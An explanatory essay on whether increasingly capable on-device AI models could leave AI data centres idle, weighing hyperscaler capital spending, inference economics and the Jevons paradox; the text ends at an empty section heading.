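# Could Capable On-Device AI Models Leave Data Centres Idle?

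## What the question asks and what is being built

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that create and run artificial intelligence models. Five American technology companies are on course to spend about $770 billion in 2026, most of it on AI and the buildings and machines it needs. Meanwhile, developers have made useful models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, and those models keep improving. If a phone can draft a letter or summarise a meeting, that work doesn't need a data centre, and some of the machines these companies are buying may end up underused.

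The worry mixes an engineering question, whether data centres will be used, with an accounting question, whether they will make money. The two are easy to confuse, but a data centre can run at full capacity and still lose money. A model can also move from one company's data centre to another's.

### What a data centre contains

The computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Operators pack them into cabinets called racks. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia that holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove all the heat from an AI rack, so operators pump liquid coolant through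 metal plates on the chips. The electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, with diesel generators in reserve.

Less than half of that electricity reaches a GPU. Epoch AI calculates that at peak operation a centre needs 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs use, because other server parts, network switches and cooling also draw power, and some is lost. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion buys computing hardware and $14 billion pays for everything else, including the building shell, electrical and cooling equipment, labour and land. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, take around two years to build and need as much electricity as Seattle.

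### Training and inference

These machines do two kinds of work. Training creates or improves a model, and inference runs a finished model to answer requests. The model processes and produces text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and providers usually bill by the token.

No phone will take over the training of frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date. Epoch AI calculated that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, even if the tablet had enough memory, which it doesn't. The computing used to train frontier models has also grown about fivefold a year. Devices can therefore take only inference away from data centres.

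S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) describes inference as likely to bring in more revenue than training eventually. Training earns nothing until somebody pays to use the model, so a large loss of inference would also take away income needed to pay for training.

Being close to the user gives a device almost no speed advantage for written answers. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a frontier model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games may be exceptions.

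### Three places to run a small model

An on-device model runs on the user's own phone, laptop or desktop computer. The user has bought the chip and pays for the electricity, and the request need not leave the device. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, points out that running models locally shifts the cost of inference into hardware, memory, energy and management but does not remove it. He names memory as the biggest constraint. He also notes that the firms promoting local AI have a commercial interest in it. Intel, for example, gains if the personal computer plays a larger part.

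The same small model could run on a server that a company owns and keeps on its premises. Hardware makers now offer storage systems and private appliances for this purpose, mainly to firms that want their documents to stay in the building. The model could also run in a cloud data centre, where it shares chips with other customers' work and the operator can process many requests in one pass, a technique called batching.

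Much of the public argument conflates these three. It often starts from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by only about four months. That is bad for companies whose income depends on keeping their models closed. It implies much less about data centres, because a customer who switches to an open-weight model may well run it on rented cloud chips, in which case the work has not moved to a device. If the new model is smaller, each request needs less computing, and demand falls by that much unless people send more requests.

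A company's own server falls between a personal device and a cloud data centre. If a company moves its AI work from the cloud to its own server, the cloud provider loses that work, but the company still buys server hardware, quite possibly from the same chipmaker. The move could therefore hurt Amazon without hurting Nvidia.

A phone feature does not always run on the phone. Apple builds models into its operating system, which chooses where each task runs. It sends harder tasks to Apple's own cloud, and the user may never know where a task ran.

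### How much companies are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Most capital expenditure on AI comes from hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies that build their own data centres. These companies define capital expenditure differently on calls with investors, so Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* uses the financial filings of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle instead. It counts cash spending plus new finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like purchases. On this measure, spending has grown about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about $1 billion more than Epoch AI had projected in February. If the trend continues, spending will reach $770 billion in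 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

*Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) give close equivalents for the following two quarters. The counts differ slightly in what they include.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $140.6 billion | Five | Epoch AI |
| Q1 2026 | $156.1 billion | Five | Epoch AI |
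| Q2 2026 | $181.5 billion | Five | Chen |
| Q3 2026 | Over $210 billion | Four, without Oracle | Fitzgerald |

At Epoch AI's growth rate, all five companies together would have spent roughly $205 billion in the third quarter, so spending is running somewhat ahead of the trend. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and he thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but this was because other firms were late delivering capacity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Analysts' consensus forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay almost level until 2030.

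These totals include some spending that isn't on AI and leave out AI spending by other companies. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) forecast that December that about 75% of the five companies' spending would go to AI and the rest to traditional cloud services. Epoch AI finds that the five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of the rest belongs to neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells at 2.5% of the country's economic output in the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024.

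Nvidia's sales show the same boom. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, the company had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of that, while neoclouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times their total of a year before. Revenue from edge computing, which is the rest of the business, grew by 42% to $8.2 billion, while data-centre revenue grew by 110%. These figures give no sign of work moving to devices, but they are weak evidence either way, since most phones and laptops run AI on other companies' chips.

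### Idle, unprofitable and written down

Utilisation is the share of available computing time or capacity that is in use. Idle compute is installed data-centre capacity that has no paying or productive use. Some slack is normal. Epoch AI assumed 71% utilisation when it modelled the yearly cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre. Its estimate was about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital, with the price of chips and buildings spread over their expected lives.

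Suppose now that so much capacity comes onto the market that prices fall, and that the owner of such a centre finds a buyer for every hour of the year, but only at a low rate:

- Revenue, with every hour sold: $7.0 billion
- Cost of the year: $8.5 billion

Even with every chip in use, the owner loses $1.5 billion, or slightly more, because full use takes more electricity than the model assumes. Shutting down would lose more. On Epoch AI's assumptions about power use and prices, electricity is only about $0.6 billion of the yearly cost. Most of the rest is for equipment and buildings that the owner has already paid for or borrowed against. Switching off the machines would save the electricity and a few smaller expenses but give up $7 billion in revenue. A glut of computing should therefore appear first as falling prices, with idle data centres coming later, if at all, so anyone who looks only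 at utilisation could miss it.

Accounting adds a further delay. A company pays for a data centre up front but deducts the cost from profit gradually, as depreciation over the asset's life. It can therefore report a profit for years while spending more cash than it brings in. Epoch AI found hyperscalers' capital expenditure growing at about 70% a year and their cash from operations at about 23%, and expected capital expenditure to exceed operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. All five hyperscalers were still profitable. In that quarter, by Fitzgerald's figures, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in.

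A stranded asset is one that cannot earn back its cost because conditions changed before the end of its expected life. An impairment is the write-down accountants make when an asset is worth less than the books say, sometimes long after the economic loss occurred. The research firm Gartner has tried to estimate how large impairments could become in the AI build-out. Chips can be stranded or impaired while they are still running. Both outcomes depend heavily on how long the hardware is expected to last. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt centre costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. With the longer life, the owner in the example would break even.

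### What would have to happen

For on-device models to strand data centres, five things must hold together.

1. **Devices do the work well enough.** The test is the work that people now send to data centres, including the long tasks of agents, which are models that carry out a job over many steps and use many more tokens than a single answer.

2. **Users and developers move the work there.** Ability alone moves nothing. Mitchell expects cost and privacy to push routine tasks towards the device, and suggests that whoever controls the interface may also control where each task runs. Apple, which controls a good many interfaces, is not among the five big builders and has less to lose from such a move than they do.

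3. **New demand does not make good the loss.** In mid-2026 Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew three- to fourfold. The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge, but it describes a shortage. Work that left a data centre under those conditions would make room for someone else's.

4. **It happens within the hardware's life.** Alphabet says that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. A shift to devices in the late 2030s would come too late to strand the chips of 2026, though it could still catch the buildings.

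5. **Someone has committed money that they cannot recover.** Here there is little doubt. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, lists what Alphabet had promised by the end of September: $924.4 billion of future purchases and $130.5 billion of leases that have yet to begin. The purchases include some things unrelated to AI, such as video rights. A further $98.5 billion of guarantees covers other companies' data centres and power equipment, so Alphabet could lose money on buildings that it neither owns nor uses.

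Views on this question fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that capable devices will take over so much inference that a large part of the data centres will lack paying work. The second holds that cheaper AI, wherever it runs, will lead people to use so much more of it that the data centres stay full. The third holds that companies are building more than customers will pay for, whatever phones and laptops can do. This third view does not depend on the first two links of the chain, because a data centre that never finds enough customers loses money just as surely as one whose customers have left.

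## The case that on-device models will leave data centres idle

Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, made the best-known statement of this position in a podcast interview with Prakhar Gupta. He said the biggest threat to a data centre would come "if the intelligence can be packed locally on a chip" in the user's device, because requests would no longer need to go to one central place. Mukesh (2026), in *'The Biggest Threat Is...'*, reported the remark on 5 January, and The Hans India's *Perplexity CEO Warns On-Device AI Could Upend the Data Centre Boom* gives the fullest account of the conversation.

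Srinivas expects local models to be private, quick to respond and personal. "You own it. It's your brain," he told Gupta. Open Magazine's *Why Data Centres May Become Obsolete* lists email, web research, scheduling and navigating apps among the jobs he has in mind. The model would also learn its owner's habits by adjusting itself while in use. If devices can do most of this, Srinivas asks, why commit between $500 billion and $5 trillion to central facilities? He would keep training and the heaviest work in data centres. He also concedes that nobody has yet released an on-device model that can handle complex tasks reliably. Phones and laptops still drain their batteries, overheat and read their memory too slowly.

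Perplexity has a financial interest in on-device AI because its service depends on data centres, and it doesn't have to pay a cloud provider for answers produced on customers' laptops. It has since launched Portable Computer, an agent that starts every task on the user's machine and asks permission before sending a step to the cloud. The technology blogger David Rosenthal describes the agent in *Small Is Beautiful (Updated 2x)* (2026), on DSHR's Blog. However, Benzinga's *Perplexity CEO Says On-Device AI Threatens Data Centers* names Nvidia and Jeff Bezos among Perplexity's backers, and neither would gain much if data centres sat idle.

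### Klement's forecast

In August, the investment writer Joachim Klement argued in *If this is true, the hyperscalers are toast* (2026) that the threat Srinivas had described as possible had largely arrived. His evidence is *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025), a study from Stanford University and the company Together AI that compared small models on local chips with large models in the cloud. By Klement's reading, the best small model equalled or beat the large one on 98.6% of chat requests and 62.5% of reasoning tasks. He weights the two figures by how often people ask for each kind of task, gets 81.2%, and concludes that small models can already replace data centres in "four out of five use cases".

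He concludes that the hyperscalers will never earn enough to justify their spending, and that data centres may be the worst investment in AI. He thinks Nvidia's best hope is to sell cheaper chips for desktop computers instead of data-centre GPUs. OpenAI and Anthropic can sell small models too, he argues, but at thinner margins, because Chinese developers and IBM already give capable ones away.

Klement concedes that small models succeed less than half the time as agents, and that the models an iPhone can run are much worse than those on a desktop. His figures also count only the small model that did best on each question, and no user can perfectly predict which one that will be. He reverses the energy comparison too, writing that local models deliver about seven times as much per watt as cloud models, whereas Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that cloud chips running the same model were 1.4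 to 7.4 times as efficient as local ones. The savings in their study come from using smaller models for easy questions, which data centres can also do.

Another limitation is that Klement's 80% is a share of requests rather than of computing. A request to correct a paragraph counts the same as a request to spend the afternoon rewriting a program, though the second needs far more computing. Devices could therefore handle 80% of requests while data centres still did most of the computing.

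### Jefferies and the company server

In September the investment bank Jefferies linked small models directly to stranded data centres. *小模型本地部署“抢走”云端算力需求，万亿美元数据中心资本开支面临考验* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, sets out the bank's reasoning. Small models are improving and cost less to run, so companies may move AI work out of the cloud, as banks and others with sensitive data already want to do. A company could therefore use more AI every year and still buy less computing from a hyperscaler. Investors expect Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to spend a combined $990 billion in 2027. If demand for central computing grows too slowly to support that spending, some of the data centres will not earn back their cost.

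Jefferies mostly uses "local" to mean a company's own servers, not phones. One motive for the move is to depend less on AI providers. Thomson Reuters recently spent about $40 million over two years adapting an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, partly to rely less on Anthropic, according to DSHR's Blog. Thomson Reuters could still run that model on rented cloud chips.

Jefferies also cites some signs of spare capacity, including an index suggesting that Anthropic's servers have become less busy since early 2026 and talks in July about Meta renting up to $10 billion of capacity to Anthropic over two years. It takes the talks as evidence that the big data-centre builders need outside customers, but they are equally evidence that Anthropic wanted more computing power.

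Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* (2026) reports that the bank warned in July, before it turned to small models, about the danger from cheap, open Chinese models. That danger differs from the one posed by on-device AI, because open models can be too large to run locally. Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the stored numbers that make up a model), far too many for an ordinary PC. Toby Nangle of the *Financial Times*, whom DSHR's Blog quotes at length, sees such models as a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, and small local ones as the possible problem for data centres.

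### Train centrally, run locally

In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) propose that laboratories train models in data centres, then ship them as software that runs on users' own hardware. They think inference stays in data centres partly out of habit, because the first AI services ran on training machines when they weren't being used for training, and partly because billing by the token suits the owners. Their design gives each user a personal computer costing $1,500 to $5,000 and each office a shared workstation, and uses the cloud for problems that neither can solve.

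The design depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 38 gigabytes after quantisation, which means storing each number with fewer bits. To produce one token, the chip must read all 38. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip reads about 400 gigabytes a second, so:

400 ÷ 38 ≈ 10.5 tokens a second

That is fast enough for one person reading along. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, generates about 90 tokens a second but costs some 20 times as much, by the paper's estimate. The paper concludes that consumer hardware can already serve 70–80% of companies' AI requests. Speed alone cannot establish this, because the answers must also be good enough.

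Their most striking number is a saving of 19 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. They assume the following:

- One billion people each make 30 requests a day, or about 11 trillion requests a year.
- Each request has 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output.
- The same 70-billion-parameter model answers it in either place.
- Sending everything to the cloud takes 21.9 terawatt-hours, and keeping everything on personal computers and office workstations takes 2.9.

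The paper's cloud figure works out at 2 watt-hours a request, which its table doesn't support. The table assumes that 32 people share an H100 and assigns each a thirty-second of its power, which gives 0.10 watt-hours a request. (The table is labelled in milliwatt-hours, but the calculation gives watt-hours.) The paper then multiplies by 32, which cancels the sharing, whereas for the office workstation it divides by the number of users. With the sharing counted once, a request takes 0.10 watt-hours in the cloud and 0.52 on the laptop. That cloud figure covers only the GPU. Adding the rest of the data centre, at Epoch AI's 2.44 watts for each GPU watt, brings it to 0.25, about the same as the 0.26 implied by the paper's local total, so the saving almost disappears.

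Their hardware estimate is a bigger problem for the prediction that data centres will sit idle. They calculate that serving all one billion people from the cloud would take about 35,000 H100s, costing $1.3 billion. The speeds in their table imply closer to 190,000, costing nearly $7 billion, even if requests arrived evenly through the day. Either sum is less than 1% of what the five big builders are spending in 2026. If ordinary chat with a mid-sized model needs so little equipment, moving all of it to laptops would leave very little data-centre capacity idle. The first author has patents pending on parts of the proposed system.

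### The argument in steps

These writers differ about the machine they have in mind, but they share most of an argument. It runs as follows.

1. **Most requests are easy.** This is a claim of fact. The Stanford study supports it for single questions with single answers, and Nangle was struck by how basic most requests appear to be. Nobody in this camp has shown that easy requests make up most of the computing.

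2. **"Good enough" is a fixed bar, and small models pass it.** Whether they pass it today is a question of fact, and for much drafting, summarising and looking things up they do. That the bar will stay put is a forecast.

3. **On a device already bought, each extra answer is nearly free.** This is a fact about anyone who owns a suitable machine. At Vinjam and Narukulla's 0.52 watt-hours, 30 requests a day for a year use 5.7 kilowatt-hours, or about 50 cents' worth of electricity at the industrial price they assume. Few phones or cheap laptops have the 48 gigabytes of memory that their entry-level computer requires, however, and somebody who pays extra for memory in order to run AI hasn't had it free. That most people will own such machines is a forecast.

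4. **Privacy, speed and offline use add to the pull.** A local model can keep a document on the machine, and it goes on working when the provider doesn't. One morning in early September 2026, services from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google all had trouble within a few hours of one another. Speed is the weak member of this group: the laptop saves a fraction of a second on the network and then writes at about a ninth of the H100's pace. How many people will change their habits for the sake of privacy is a forecast.

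5. **Developers want to avoid paying by the token.** The incentive is real. UncoverAlpha, an investment newsletter, quotes complaints from companies that had spent their whole 2026 AI budget in the first quarter. But a developer can also cut the bill by choosing a cheaper cloud model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek now offers one with prices starting at a fraction of a cent per million tokens. That developers will prefer the device is a forecast.

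6. **So most inference moves to devices, and the data centres lack work.** This is a forecast too, and it requires something that the other steps don't supply: new uses must not fill the space. Klement assumes as much when he goes from replaceable tasks to "many fewer data centres". Jefferies is more careful and makes the outcome depend on how fast demand grows.

### Why good enough would do

The argument requires only that a model on a laptop do a given task well enough, even if the best cloud model is far more capable. Someone who wants a summary of a meeting, for example, has no reason to pay for a model that can also prove theorems if the local model's summary is accurate and complete. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that personal computers took work from mainframes in the same way, by meeting users' needs without outperforming the larger machines.

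Tunguz, a venture investor, writes that for much everyday knowledge work there is "no reason to send the query to the data ...". He would give each machine a router, a program that keeps easy requests local and sends hard ones to the cloud. He grants that data centres use energy more efficiently because they can process many requests together, but argues that a request handled on a laptop doesn't need a data centre.

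Customers do seem to settle for models that are good enough, at least when choosing among cloud models. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reproduces billing data from the payments company Ramp for July 2026. Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable widely sold model, took 8% of spending on the company's models, while the cheaper Opus 4.8 took 28%. This supports the second premise but does little to support the conclusion, since both models run in data centres. Anthropic's annualised revenue also rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, so customers were not spending less in total.

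### If the frontier keeps moving

An obvious objection is that by the time a laptop can do what the best model does today, the best model will do something more valuable, and people will want that instead.

Proponents reply, first, that old tasks do not become harder when new models appear. A small model that can write a good letter this year will still be able to write one next year. Small models also gain from progress at the frontier, because developers can train them on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. UncoverAlpha cites an Epoch AI finding that frontier models themselves now have roughly a tenth as many parameters as GPT-4 had.

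Rosenthal's reply on DSHR's Blog concerns timing. AI companies have signed long contracts for computing, but they start paying only when a data centre is ready, typically two to three years after signing. Drawing on an essay by a writer called Groundbreaker, he puts the payments due in 2027 and 2028 at $852 billion, whether or not the companies use the computing, compared with current revenue of perhaps $100 billion a year. Even if frontier models later improve further, his argument holds if businesses decide, when those bills arrive, that the gap between a local model and a frontier one is too small to justify paying several times as much as they do now.

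Timing makes the argument more concrete, but even without competition from laptops, AI companies could fail to quadruple their revenue because customers don't want that much AI at the price. The reply about old tasks also applies only to those tasks. The Stanford researchers sorted reasoning questions into five levels of difficulty, and local models' success at the hardest level rose only from 3.3% to 4.7% between 2023 and 2025. Rosenthal accepts that such work will stay in data centres, but he expects the models that do it to be so expensive that "almost no-one can afford them". If he is wrong about the price, those few difficult jobs could keep many chips busy.

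## The case that cheaper AI will raise demand for data centres

The second camp expects cheaper AI to create more new work for data centres than on-device models take away. Its argument comes from a debate about coal. In the 1860s many people in Britain feared that the country's coal would run out, and others replied that better engines and furnaces would make it last. In *The Coal Question* (1865), William Stanley Jevons called that reply "wholly a confusion of ideas" and argued that using coal more efficiently would make the country burn more of it. Economists now call this outcome the Jevons paradox.

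Jevons reasoned that an industry's total coal use is the number of works multiplied by the coal each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, iron-making becomes more profitable and investors build more furnaces. Iron gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improved ones save. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third while their total coal use had risen tenfold, so their iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

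Some of the extra coal went to uses that had previously been too expensive. Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone ran it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". As engines improved, they spread to mines, factories, railways and ships.

### The DeepSeek episode

The paradox became part of the AI debate in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it said was as good as OpenAI's o1. According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek had reportedly spent far less on developing R1, and its app displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. DeepSeek's models were also cheap to run. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* puts the planned price of another model, V3, at less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude. Investors reasoned that if good AI needed fewer chips,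 AI companies would buy fewer, so they sold technology shares, particularly Nvidia's.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he posted on January 27, predicting that use would "skyrocket" as AI became more efficient. Two days later he told investors that DeepSeek was "all good news" (Dyos, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella thinks the DeepSeek drama is ‘all good news’*). Nadella had an interest in calming Microsoft's shareholders, but analysts at Bank of America made the same argument that week.

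The five biggest data-centre builders kept increasing their capital expenditure through 2025 and 2026, so investors who sold Nvidia shares because they expected chip purchases to collapse were wrong over those two years. But efficiency may not have caused the increase. The same companies were racing to build larger models and might have spent as much without DeepSeek.

The episode is also poor evidence about phones and laptops, because DeepSeek made computing in data centres cheaper, whereas an on-device model moves work out of them. DeepSeek kept its costs down with techniques for running a data centre, splitting tasks over many chips and beginning each step before the previous one had finished, so that few chips sat idle.

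### When efficiency raises consumption

Whether efficiency raises or lowers the demand for computing depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price. Economists measure that response with the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. In the simplest model ε is the same at every price, and use is:

Q = A·p^(−ε)

Q is the amount of AI service that people use, say the number of documents they have summarised, and p is the price of each summary. A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the summaries are and how many people know about the product. Suppose that one unit of computing costs c and produces e summaries. The price is then p = c/e, and the computing needed is:

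C = Q/e = A·c^(−ε)·e^(ε−1)

If A and c stay the same, the computing needed is proportional to e^(ε−1). When e doubles, each summary takes half as much computing, so the total rises only if people want more than twice as many summaries, which requires ε to be greater than 1.

In AI, e seems to have grown very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research at Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. Costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

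Roodman and Bye warn against treating these numbers as exact, since test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. At the 13-fold rate, a year of progress would have the following effects.

| Elasticity (ε) | Use, compared with before | Computing needed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 |
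| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 28 | 2.2 |

At an elasticity of 0.8, people use nearly eight times as much AI, but data centres still lose 40% of their work. A large rise in use therefore doesn't prove that cheaper AI will raise demand for data centres.

The table treats the whole price fall as a gain in efficiency. Some of it may have come from cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. If so, the last column still gives the change in customer spending, but the amount of computing would rise by more than spending, because each dollar buys more of it.

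Data centre owners need revenue as well as demand for computing. In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, Tunguz (2026) contrasts two commodities whose use grew greatly. Use of artificial light rose 25,000-fold but revenue from it stayed flat as a share of the economy, while total sales of copper grew. He thinks GPUs have behaved more like copper so far, because the rents neoclouds charge for them rose 48% in the past year.

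Elasticities above 1 are unusual in energy, where economists have studied the question most. Drivers of efficient cars travel somewhat further but still burn less fuel, and most researchers find the same pattern elsewhere, according to NPR's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025). Jevons was writing about an industrialising country that kept finding new uses for coal. The second camp believes AI is at a similar stage.

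Estimates of the elasticity for AI vary widely. Tunguz calculates 6.8 from data on the model marketplace OpenRouter, while Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, sees it falling towards zero. Elasticity is hard to estimate because A changes whenever a better model comes out, so a rise in use after a price cut may have little to do with the price.

*Jevons or Bust*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts less weight on elasticity. It argues that the size of the build-out hardly matters as long as real, lasting consumption keeps growing, and contrasts this with the speculative demand that led to unused optical fibre in an earlier boom. Suppliers describe a shortage. Tomasz Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting capacity to fall short of demand in 2026 and probably in 2027.

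### More computing, but where?

Even an elasticity well above 1 would establish only that the world will do more computing. The Jevons paradox concerns the total use of a resource, and a summary written on a laptop adds to that total just as one written in Texas does. Demand for data centres is:

D = C × s

Here s is the share of computing that stays in data centres. If ε is 1.3 and total computing grows 2.2 times, data centres gain work if they keep more than about 46% of the total. If they keep less, they lose work even though total computing has grown.

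The progress that increases C will also tend to reduce s, because a model that needs less computing for the same answer is easier to fit on a phone. If a 13-fold gain in efficiency also halved the central share, data-centre demand would grow only if ε exceeded about 1.27.

Jevons's argument about coal had the same weakness, because other fuels could replace coal. He considered petroleum as a substitute but dismissed it, partly because he thought its supply "far more limited and uncertain". Britain later turned to other sources of energy, as NPR points out, and the collapse he feared never came. Just as a country can use more energy while its coal mines close, people could use more AI while data centres sit idle, by running it on their own devices.

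### Work that would stay in data centres

The second camp therefore has to explain why much of the new work would be done in data centres. Some of it may need models too large for a personal device. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives two examples of what each new generation of models makes possible: fixing a bug that runs through an entire codebase, and making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Customers with such problems buy nothing until a model can handle them, just as some factories had no use for Savery's engine. Their demand would be new, since phones could not have done the work.

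Other new uses need only a model that a laptop can run, but they run it thousands of times. CatalystNeuro mentions one such use, reading every scientific paper on a topic. Suppose there are 10,000 papers and each needs a 500-token summary, or 5 million tokens in all. A laptop running a 70-billion-parameter model at the 10.5 tokens a second that Vinjam and Narukulla calculated would take five and a half days to write the summaries. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at the 90 tokens a second given in the same paper, would take just under an hour, and less if each chip worked on several summaries at once. Somebody who wants all the summaries today will therefore rent chips in a data centre.

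Agents are the most likely source of heavy demand, because a single job can keep one running for hours. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents and automating more work. It also cites a study by the consultancy Bain, which found that the cost of tokens halved during 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, to five and a half times its earlier level. Those figures imply that spending nearly tripled. Bain says one reason for the increase is that agents use more tokens. Small models are still poor at agents' work, as Klement concedes.

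Data centres are also getting better at running agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in agentic inference capacity at 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. That should make agents cheaper to run centrally, but demand for them would have to grow 4.6-fold a year to use all that capacity.

Requests that start on a device can also create work for data centres, since Apple's and Perplexity's systems both pass some tasks to the cloud. Suppose a group of people used to send 100 requests a day to a data centre. With a free assistant on their phones, they make 1,000 a day, and the phones handle 900 and pass on the hardest 100. The data centre receives as many requests as before, but each now takes more computing. Use could easily grow by less than this, however. If people made only 300 requests a day and the phones passed on the same tenth, the data centre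 would receive 30.

Easy work might also stay in data centres because the cloud keeps getting cheaper. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, similarly argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than it seems, because those companies' own models also cost less each year at any given level of performance. At GPT-5.6 Luna's price of $0.0004 a question, someone who asked 30 questions a day would pay about $4.40 a year, and few people would buy a better laptop to save that amount.

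### Paying for the best model

Many in this camp also doubt that customers will settle for a model that is good enough. Bain's analysts found that companies feel compelled to upgrade to newer models instead of saving money by staying with old ones. The 13-fold fall applies to a fixed level of performance, so a company that always buys the newest model doesn't get that saving. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models has risen three- to eighteenfold a year while fixed performance has become cheaper. If customers keep paying for models that need more computing per answer, demand for data centres could grow even with an elasticity below 1, which makes this a separate argument from the Jevons paradox.

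Competition could also raise the standard for "good enough". If attackers use the latest model to look for weaknesses in a bank's software, the bank can't safely defend itself with last year's model. A law firm may likewise be reluctant to use an older model than the firm on the other side of a case.

There is some evidence that customers will pay more for quality. Tomasz Tunguz (2025) reported that even drastic price differences don't fully shift customers to open models, and that the owners of closed models can still charge more for critical work. The best models also have plenty of room to improve. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Customers with similar work have good reason to want the next model.

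Other evidence points the other way. Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus 5, and it took only a small share of spending in Ramp's July data. Tunguz gives its launch date as July 24, so that data would cover only about a week of sales. After using up its 2026 AI budget in four months, Uber capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to Rogelberg.

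Companies that sell frontier models also have to keep improving them. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less, so a company that stopped improving its models would soon be selling something its customers could run at home.

### Tasks with a ceiling

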